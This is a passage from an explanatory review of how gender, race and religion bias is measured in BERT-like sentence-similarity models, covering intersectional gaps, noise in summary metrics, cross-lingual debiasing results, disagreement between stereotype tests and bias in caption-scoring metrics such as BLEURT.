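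Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, found differences of this kind in another BERT task, predicting whether one sentence plausibly follows another. They used the sentence "Tomorrow is supposed to be cooler than today", which should not follow a sentence about a weekend retreat. BERT gave it a 1.5% probability of following a sentence about gentlemen at a men's retreat, but a probability of over 99% when the first sentence was about ladies at a women's retreat.

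Many other cases showed almost no difference, so Dawkins and colleagues averaged only the most biased 10%. They tried other thresholds, and the ranking of the debiasing methods stayed the same.

On Bias-STS-B, the most biased 10% would be 1,698 matched items. The top tenth of any set of noisy differences is well above the average, so the result needs a baseline. If the differences follow a normal distribution around zero, their average size in the top tenth is about 2.6 times the overall average size. A much higher ratio would mean that relatively few sentences account for most of the gap. Those sentences would be worth reading, since they might share a profession or contain an error.

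### Combined identities

Bias-STS-B varies one attribute at a time. Its gender sentences don't mention race or religion, and its race and religion sentences refer to "the Black person" or "the Hindu person" without giving a gender, so no sentence describes a Black woman or a Muslim man.

Jain and colleagues aim to reduce several biases, including intersectional bias, which they define as bias from a combination of attributes. Their evidence comes from a test of toxic-comment detection, where MAFIA improved a measure of accuracy by 1.33% on comments about psychiatric or mental illness, which none of its adapters covered. But mental illness is a separate attribute, not a combination of gender, race and religion, and this was the smallest of the nine improvements they list.

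Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example of unfairness that testing one attribute at a time can miss. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts all the Black men and white women but no one else. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair when gender and race are tested separately, although it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

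A similarity model could behave in the same way. In this invented example, the scores are for the same profession sentence:

| | Man | Woman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| White | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The averages show no difference by gender or race, but changing either one always moves the score by 0.4. Δ would detect this if the sentences named both attributes, because it averages the absolute differences, whereas in a signed average the changes of −0.4 and 0.4 cancel. Bias-STS-B, though, has no sentences that name both. A model could score "a man" and "a woman" alike, and "a Black person" and "a white person" alike, but score "a Black woman" very differently, and the test would not detect it.

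Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common debiasing methods often met fairness limits on single attributes but violated them on combined groups. Wilson and Caliskan's CV-ranking results, mentioned earlier, are closer to sentence similarity. The models they tested rarely favoured women's names, yet put Black men at a disadvantage.

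Testing every combination of seven genders, ten races and eleven religions would take a lot of computation, because the 770 combinations produce about 13 million sentence pairs with the existing templates and professions. A smaller test of two genders and ten races would be practical. It has 20 combinations and 339,600 sentence pairs, fewer than half as many pairs as the full religion test.

Researchers can also divide people too finely. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassifies. They therefore require fairness only for groups that a simple rule on protected attributes can define, such as "Black and female". Finding the worst-treated of these groups can still be computationally hard when there are many attributes, although standard machine-learning methods can often find it in practice.

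For yes-or-no outputs, *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that compares every pair of combined groups $i$ and $j$. It requires that for each possible output $y$,

$$P(y \mid i) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(y \mid j)$$

and a smaller $\varepsilon$ is fairer. Suppose one group gets a favourable answer 90% of the time and another 60%. The favourable rates differ by a factor of 1.5, but the unfavourable rates, 10% and 40%, differ by a factor of 4, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Similarity scores are not probabilities, so the closest equivalent is the largest difference between any two combined identities.

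### The largest gap, the power mean and the full table

The simplest alternative to an average is the largest gap. A compromise between the two is the power mean, which the organisers of the Jigsaw contest used. In that contest, entrants built models to detect toxic comments without wrongly flagging harmless ones such as "I am a gay man". The organisers measured accuracy for each identity and combined the results $m_1, \ldots, m_N$ as

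$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = -5$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. A negative $p$ gives more weight to low values, and as $p$ becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest value. The formula is meant for scores where higher is better, so the table below uses 1 − Δ for gender, race and religion.

| Model | Average gap | Largest gap | Power mean of 1 − Δ |
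|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.113 | 0.18 (gender) | 0.878 |
| BERT with the race adapter | 0.113 | 0.19 (religion) | 0.875 |
| BERT with the religion adapter | 0.113 | 0.19 (gender) | 0.875 |
| BERT with MAFIA | 0.077 | 0.12 (gender) | 0.920 |
| XLM-R | 0.127 | 0.14 (race) | 0.873 |
| XLM-R with MAFIA | 0.217 | 0.46 (gender) | 0.654 |

XLM-R's gender gap lowers the power mean much more than the ordinary average. For the fused XLM-R, the ordinary average of 1 − Δ is 0.783, while the power mean is 0.654. For BERT the two are nearly equal, at 0.887 and 0.878, because its values of 1 − Δ are so close together that the choice of $p$ hardly matters.

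None of these summaries distinguishes the race adapter from the religion adapter. Their gaps are the same three numbers in a different order, so any formula that treats the attributes equally gives both models the same result. Only the full table shows that one has a large gap for religion and the other for gender.

The Jigsaw formula can also hide a weak result for one group when it combines many. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used it to summarise how well hate-speech models did on posts about ten communities. The best model scored about 0.8 overall but only about 0.7 on posts about Asians. In an invented case where nine communities score 0.83 and one scores 0.70, the ordinary average is 0.817 and the power mean is 0.809.

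The contest already scored each identity against a background of other comments, using measures that *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced. One of them checks whether a model ranks toxic comments that don't mention a group above harmless ones that do. All the harmless comments mention the same group, so results for other groups can't hide mistakes about it. The power mean then partly undoes this separation by combining the groups' scores.

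Another option is to put the attributes on a common scale before averaging. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark for language models, describes doing this for a legal task with three attributes. But its formula averages the raw disparities and then rescales the result, so an attribute with large raw disparities still dominates the average. For the same task, the benchmark also reports the largest deviation of any group from the overall result, which does not have this problem.

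### Noise in measured gaps

The largest gap is more sensitive to noise than the average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of differences between groups and found that chance inflates all of them. Even if a model performs equally well on every group, the measured results will differ a little, and these summaries count every difference as disparity. For the variance between groups, the inflation has a simple formula. If $Y_k$ is the measured result for group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true value and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, then with $K$ groups

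$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the group averages corrects for sampling error. Suppose the average scores of seven groups have a variance of 0.004 and each average has a standard error of 0.05. The corrected variance is 0.004 − 0.0025 = 0.0015, so the estimated standard deviation between groups falls from 0.063 to 0.039.

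The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners that the model correctly identified seemed to vary clearly by race and by age. With it, the true variation could have been zero. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up 0.1% of the test data. Templates avoid the problem of tiny groups because every group appears in the same number of sentences.

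The choice of summary also affects the amount of noise. Suppose $k$ groups have the same true score, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The average difference between pairs of groups, Δ, is then expected to be about 1.13$\tau$ for any $k$. The expected difference between the highest and lowest scores is also 1.13$\tau$ for two groups, but it grows to 2.70$\tau$ for seven and 3.17$\tau$ for eleven. The largest difference shows a single odd group that Δ would dilute, but noise inflates it more as groups are added.

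*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in their actions, reports an error of this kind in its first draft. The researchers compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs, and interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. If the spread was the highest score minus the lowest, noise alone would produce a ratio of about 2.2. They now compare the spread with the spread that noise alone would produce across the same number of groups.

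On Bias-STS-B, researchers can reduce noise by averaging each group's scores over all the sentences before comparing groups. With 16,980 sentences per group, independent noise would shrink by a factor of 130. The real reduction would be smaller because the sentences share templates and professions. Averaging also lets differences with opposite signs cancel, so researchers should use it alongside Δ. It doesn't reduce variation between training runs. To avoid picking a group that looks bad by chance, researchers could identify the worst group in some runs and measure its gap in others.

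### When an average is defensible

If the gaps for all attributes move in the same direction, their average moves that way too, whatever the weights. MAFIA lowered BERT's gender gap from 0.18 to 0.12, its race gap from 0.09 to 0.06 and its religion gap from 0.07 to 0.05. All three also fell relative to the spread of the scores. For the race adapter, whether the average gap falls or rises depends on the weights. If gender and race count equally, it falls when religion has less than a third of the total weight and rises when religion has more.

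An average over groups is reasonable for estimating how much two randomly chosen groups differ, provided every model is tested on the same groups and sentences. It works for quickly comparing several versions of one model. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a system is safe to use on people, because any given person may belong to the group that the model treats differently.

Publishing the average score for each group would take little space, since seven genders, ten races and eleven religions need only 28 scores per model. Readers could then see which group differs and in which direction, and calculate whichever summary suits their purpose.

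## Do the results hold for other models, languages and tests?

The results hold only in part. MAFIA lowered the average score gap in three of the four models Jain and colleagues tested, but the effect of a given set of adapters varied a lot between models. Debiasing in English usually raised useful fairness in other languages too, although that measure mostly reflects accuracy. A model that does well on Bias-STS-B can still look biased on another test.

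### Other models in the BERT family

Jain and colleagues applied MAFIA to four models:

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.113 | 0.077 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.180 | 0.087 |
| RoBERTa | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| XLM-R | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.127 | 0.217 |

The RoBERTa result is weak evidence because Jain and colleagues' model had barely learned the task, with or without MAFIA. Its ρ of 0.45 means that its scores account for about 20% of the variance in the human ratings. Fatemi and colleagues reached 0.91, or about 82%, by fine-tuning all of RoBERTa's weights. The gaps in Jain and colleagues' model may be small only because it gave most pairs similar scores. XLM-R started with an even lower ρ, and its gender gap grew sharply.

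The result for multilingual BERT, a version that Google pre-trained on about 100 languages, is more informative. Without MAFIA, the model had learned the task reasonably well, and MAFIA halved its average gap while ρ fell by only 0.02. MAFIA's higher ρ for BERT may have come from the extra trainable weights, but multilingual BERT showed no such gain in accuracy. Jain and colleagues did not publish the spread of this model's scores, so a narrower spread could still account for some of the reduction in the gap.

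The best choice of adapters differed between models, so developers can't assume that adapters chosen on one model will work on another. Fusing the race and religion adapters gave BERT an average gap of 0.10, slightly below its starting point, but gave multilingual BERT a gap of 0.38, about twice its starting point. The gender adapter alone left BERT with a ρ of 0.66 and multilingual BERT with only 0.25. Across the 11 combinations of adapters, the two models' average gaps had a correlation of 0.30, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few combinations.

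### Larger models

Webster, Lauscher, Kaneko, Jain and their colleagues all ran Bias-STS-B on BERT or closely related models. In *From Prejudice to Parity*, Rakshit, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied debiasing in larger and newer models, including Google's Gemma 7B and several dedicated embedding models. They trained a small network to remove the part of each model's single-word vectors that points along a bias direction, while changing the vectors as little as possible. To score an STS-B pair, they averaged the word vectors in each sentence and passed the two averages through another trained network.

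Debiasing changed ρ by very different amounts from model to model:

| Attribute removed | Models | Average change in ρ | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14 | 0.00 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| Race | 15 | +0.07 | −0.05 | +0.21 |
| Religion | 14 | 0.00 | −0.12 | +0.15 |

Changes this large probably have little to do with bias. It is hard to see why removing race from word vectors would raise ρ by 0.21 on a benchmark made mostly of news sentences and captions. The paper's two sets of results also contradict each other. For the embedding model bge-large, removing gender lowered ρ by 0.033 in one set and raised it by 0.105 in the other. Random variation in training the scoring network is a likely cause, so these experiments don't show whether debiasing reduces accuracy in larger models.

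They also don't show how biased the models' similarity scores are, because Rakshit and colleagues measured bias in the word vectors and on stereotype tests, not the gap in similarity scores between identity-swapped pairs. Averaging separate word vectors also ignores word order, whereas embedding models normally process the whole sentence. The CV-ranking studies described earlier used embedding models in the normal way, with mixed results.

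Bias-STS-B would also work for a chat model asked to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5, but whole-number ratings could distort the result. Suppose the model's underlying scores for the "man" and "woman" pairs differ by 0.3. If the underlying scores are spread evenly, rounding turns this gap into a full point in 30% of cases and removes it in the other 70%, so the average gap is still 0.3. If most of the scores are close to 2, almost all the ratings round to 2 and the gap almost disappears. Asking for decimals or averaging several ratings of each pair would reduce this problem.

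### Debiasing in English, testing in other languages

Lauscher and colleagues had already found that debiasing multilingual BERT with English text reduced its bias in other languages, but they did not measure accuracy there. Jain and colleagues trained their adapters on English text and tested the models on translations of STS-B and Bias-STS-B. They translated only the test set of STS-B, so the models presumably learned the similarity task in English as well. These are the results for useful fairness (Ψ), averaged over gender, race and religion:

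| Language | Multilingual BERT | With MAFIA | XLM-R | With MAFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| French | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Hindi | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Tamil | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Marathi | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Gujarati | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

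For multilingual BERT, Ψ rose in five of the seven other languages, stayed the same in Italian and fell by almost half in Swahili. For XLM-R, it rose in all seven. But Jain and colleagues do not give ρ and the gaps separately for these languages. XLM-R's Ψ also rose in English even though its average gap grew, so the increases in other languages don't show that the model became less biased.

The fall in Ψ in Swahili after debiasing, from 0.49 to 0.26, probably reflects a loss of accuracy. If multilingual BERT's average gap in Swahili was 0.18 before debiasing, the same as in English, a Ψ of 0.49 implies a ρ of about 0.60. If ρ had stayed at 0.60, the gap would have had to rise to 0.57 to bring Ψ down to 0.26. That is far above 0.38, the largest average gap in any of Jain and colleagues' English experiments.

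Jain and colleagues suggest that differences in pre-training may explain why the two models behaved differently in Swahili. A shortage of Swahili text can't be the whole explanation, because multilingual BERT improved in Gujarati, which they rank below Swahili in available resources.

### Grammar and local stereotypes

Grammatical gender can reveal a person's sex, and it can also change how many word forms two sentences share. In French, "A man is sitting" is "Un homme est assis", and "A woman is sitting" is "Une femme est assise". If the profession sentence also has a feminine article and participle, a model may score the "woman" pair higher only because its sentences share these forms.

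Researchers could estimate the effect of grammatical gender with nouns whose gender doesn't indicate a person's sex. "Une personne" (a person) is feminine and "un individu" (an individual) is masculine, but either can refer to a man or a woman. If swapping these two nouns moves the score as much as swapping "homme" and "femme" does, most of the gap comes from grammar. The two nouns also differ in tone, so the test would need several such pairs.

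Swahili has the opposite difficulty because it has no grammatical gender and uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". Researchers can still swap the words for "man" and "woman", but a large share of the swaps in English CDA text involve pronouns, and these swaps have no equivalent in Swahili. This might make debiasing transfer less well, but it doesn't explain why multilingual BERT's accuracy would fall.

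Ahn and Oh (2021) found that ethnic bias in BERT models differed between languages and reflected each language's social and historical context, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025). A translated test keeps the groups and adjectives of the English original, so it can miss stereotypes that matter more to speakers of the other language.

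### The same professions in another test

Hossain and colleagues' own test uses the same 60 occupations as Bias-STS-B, but it measures word prediction instead of similarity. They hide the pronoun in sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer" and compare the probabilities that a model gives to "he" and "she". With $N = 51$ sentences and $M = 60$ occupations, their measure is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

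A value of 0 means that the model has no preference between the pronouns, on average, for any occupation, and a value of 1 means that it typically makes one pronoun twice as likely as the other. BERT Large scored 1.98 (about 4 times as likely), and ALBERT Large scored 0.25 (about 1.2 times as likely). On Bias-STS-B, however, Webster and colleagues found a slightly higher employment correlation for ALBERT Large (0.64) than for BERT Large (0.56).

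The two results are compatible because the employment correlation measures the pattern of the differences, while Hossain and colleagues' measure reflects their size. ALBERT also splits some occupation names into pieces, which Hossain and colleagues warn can distort its predictions. The choice of pronoun also affects the scores. With "his" and "her" instead, ALBERT Large scored 2.26, close to BERT Large's 2.55.

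CDA lowered BERT Base's score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08, and Hossain and colleagues report no loss of performance on other tasks. They trained the model on only a few thousand sentences, each mentioning one of the 60 occupations in the test, so it may have become neutral about these occupations but not others.

### Why stereotype tests disagree

CrowS-Pairs, like StereoSet, is a widely used test of stereotypes in language models. It gives a model two nearly identical sentences, such as one about a wife's duty to wash the dishes and one about a husband's, and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. The score works like StereoSet's stereotype score, so 50 is ideal. The two tests can give opposite results. For religion, Jain and colleagues found that RoBERTa favored the stereotype in 69% of cases on CrowS-Pairs but in 39% on StereoSet.

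Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for the reason. They used the same scoring method to test 19 models, some debiased, on the gender sentences from both tests. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.33. Correcting or removing faulty sentences raised it to 0.45.

They then sorted the remaining 410 sentences by the kind of stereotype. Roles and behaviours, which include occupations, made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22% of StereoSet. Giving each kind equal weight raised the correlation to 0.67, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from what the sentences were about. The exact correlations are uncertain because the 19 models are variants of only four kinds of network.

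The correlation also varied by kind of stereotype. It was 0.79 for personality traits but only 0.30 for roles and behaviours, which are closest to what Bias-STS-B measures. Two tests may therefore rank models differently even if both cover similar stereotypes about what men and women do.

Some of these models also have Bias-STS-B results. The table combines Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's scores from before they equalised the weights with earlier results from Lauscher and colleagues (the score gap, Δ) and Webster and colleagues (the employment correlation, r). The CDA version of BERT Large is probably the one that Webster and colleagues released.

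| Model | Bias-STS-B | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Δ = 0.313 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| BERT Base with a debiasing adapter | Δ = 0.121 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| BERT Large | r = 0.56 | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| BERT Large with CDA | r = 0.06 | 57.6 | 62.2 |

The adapter and CDA both produced large improvements on Bias-STS-B, but neither improved both stereotype tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The adapter improved the CrowS-Pairs score, but the StereoSet score got slightly worse. CDA did not change the CrowS-Pairs score. Each stereotype test has only about 200 gender sentences, so differences of a few points could be chance. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar warn that a low bias score on one benchmark doesn't prove that a model is fair.

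### From a model's representations to its decisions

Many bias tests measure bias in a pre-trained model before it is fine-tuned for a task. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) asked in *How Far Can It Go?* whether reducing this bias makes the fine-tuned model's decisions fairer. They compared three debiasing methods, including Webster and colleagues' CDA models, on predicting people's occupations from their biographies and on detecting toxic comments.

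The tests of the pre-trained models gave conflicting results. One test compares the cosines between word vectors, and another compares the probabilities of gendered words filling a gap in a sentence. For BERT Large, the Context-debias method greatly reduced bias on the first test but increased it on the second. Another method, Sent-debias, had the opposite effects.

Tokpo and colleagues then searched the debiased vectors for gender information that these tests might have missed. They trained a classifier to distinguish vectors for words like "she" from vectors for words like "he", and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". If the classifier can still guess the stereotypical gender, the vectors still contain the association. They found that a significant amount of gender information remained, and concluded that the methods had hidden the bias instead of removing it.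 None of the methods, used alone, consistently reduced bias in the two tasks.

Bias-STS-B avoids part of this problem because researchers usually run it after fine-tuning, on the scores the model would produce in use. It therefore measures bias in a task, but only in semantic similarity. Fine-tuning the same debiased model to classify biographies changes its weights differently, and researchers can't tell from a small score gap on Bias-STS-B how much bias that training will bring back.

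### Toxic comments

Jain and colleagues tested MAFIA on a second task, using the Jigsaw contest's data on toxic comments. The contest's overall score rose from 0.88 for ordinary BERT to 0.89 for MAFIA, where 1 is perfect. The table also shows two of its parts:

| Model | Harmless comments about a group vs other toxic comments | Toxic comments about a group vs other harmless comments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
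| BERT | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Gender adapter | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Race adapter | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Religion adapter | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| MAFIA | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The first column is closest to the contest's original concern, that harmless comments were being wrongly flagged, and MAFIA did not improve it. The gain came from the second column, which measures how well a model ranks toxic comments about a group above harmless comments that don't mention it. MAFIA became better at catching abuse of these groups, but the table doesn't show that it wrongly flags fewer harmless comments about them.

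For each of the nine groups, MAFIA was better at separating toxic from harmless comments about that group. The largest improvement was 3.9%, for comments about gay and lesbian people. As with STS-B, some of the improvement could come from the fused model's extra trainable weights.

The single adapters lost only 0.01 or 0.02 overall, compared with up to 0.33 in ρ on STS-B. The contest provided far more training examples than STS-B, which probably helped the new task adapter compensate for the frozen debiasing adapter.

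### Scoring generated text

Researchers often evaluate a system that writes captions or summaries by measuring how similar its text is to a reference written by a person. Older metrics such as BLEU count matching words and phrases. Newer metrics such as BLEURT and BERTScore use BERT-like models, so they can have the same kind of bias as a similarity model.

Gao and Wan (2022), in *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested this with image captions. They chose captions that mentioned only males and whose references contained no gendered words. They then swapped the gender in each caption and compared both versions with the same references. The table shows how often the male version scored higher in two collections of captions:

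| Metric | Flickr8k (340 captions) | Composite (203 captions) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 94% | 95% |
| BARTScore | 46% | 90% |
| MoverScore | 67% | 83% |
| BERTScore | 59% | 56% |
| BLEU | 0% (always equal) | 0% (always equal) |

On Flickr8k, BLEURT's average scores were 0.297 for the male versions and 0.285 for the female ones. The difference is small but almost always favours the male version, so a developer who used BLEURT to choose between otherwise identical captions would nearly always pick that one. The employment correlation would not detect this kind of bias.

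The male versions were also always the originals, which may have affected the result. A caption about a man probably belongs to a picture of a man, so the reference may describe clothes or activities more common among men even if it doesn't mention gender. Repeating the test with captions that were originally about women would show how much of the preference comes from this. If BLEURT then favoured the female versions, it would be responding to these other details instead of preferring men in general.

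BLEU gives both versions the same score because neither "man" nor "woman" appears in the references. Although BLEU is fairer here, it is less accurate. On a larger set of 1,685 Flickr8k captions, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.59 for BLEURT. Its accuracy is lower because it counts only matching words, not because fairness requires lower accuracy.

Gao and Wan also swapped the gender in both the captions and the references, assuming that the human ratings would stay the same. BLEURT's correlation with those ratings fell from 0.586 to 0.560 and BARTScore's from 0.528 to 0.508, while BLEU's did not change. The two model-based metrics were therefore slightly less accurate on the female versions of the captions.

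In a similar test on summaries, even the scores from ROUGE, another metric that counts matching words, changed noticeably in some cases. Gao and Wan traced this to words without a one-to-one counterpart. For example, "his" and "him" both become "her", which creates matches that were not in the original text. Some of the changes in the other metrics may have the same cause, so a metric that only counts matching words is a useful control in any swap test on longer text.
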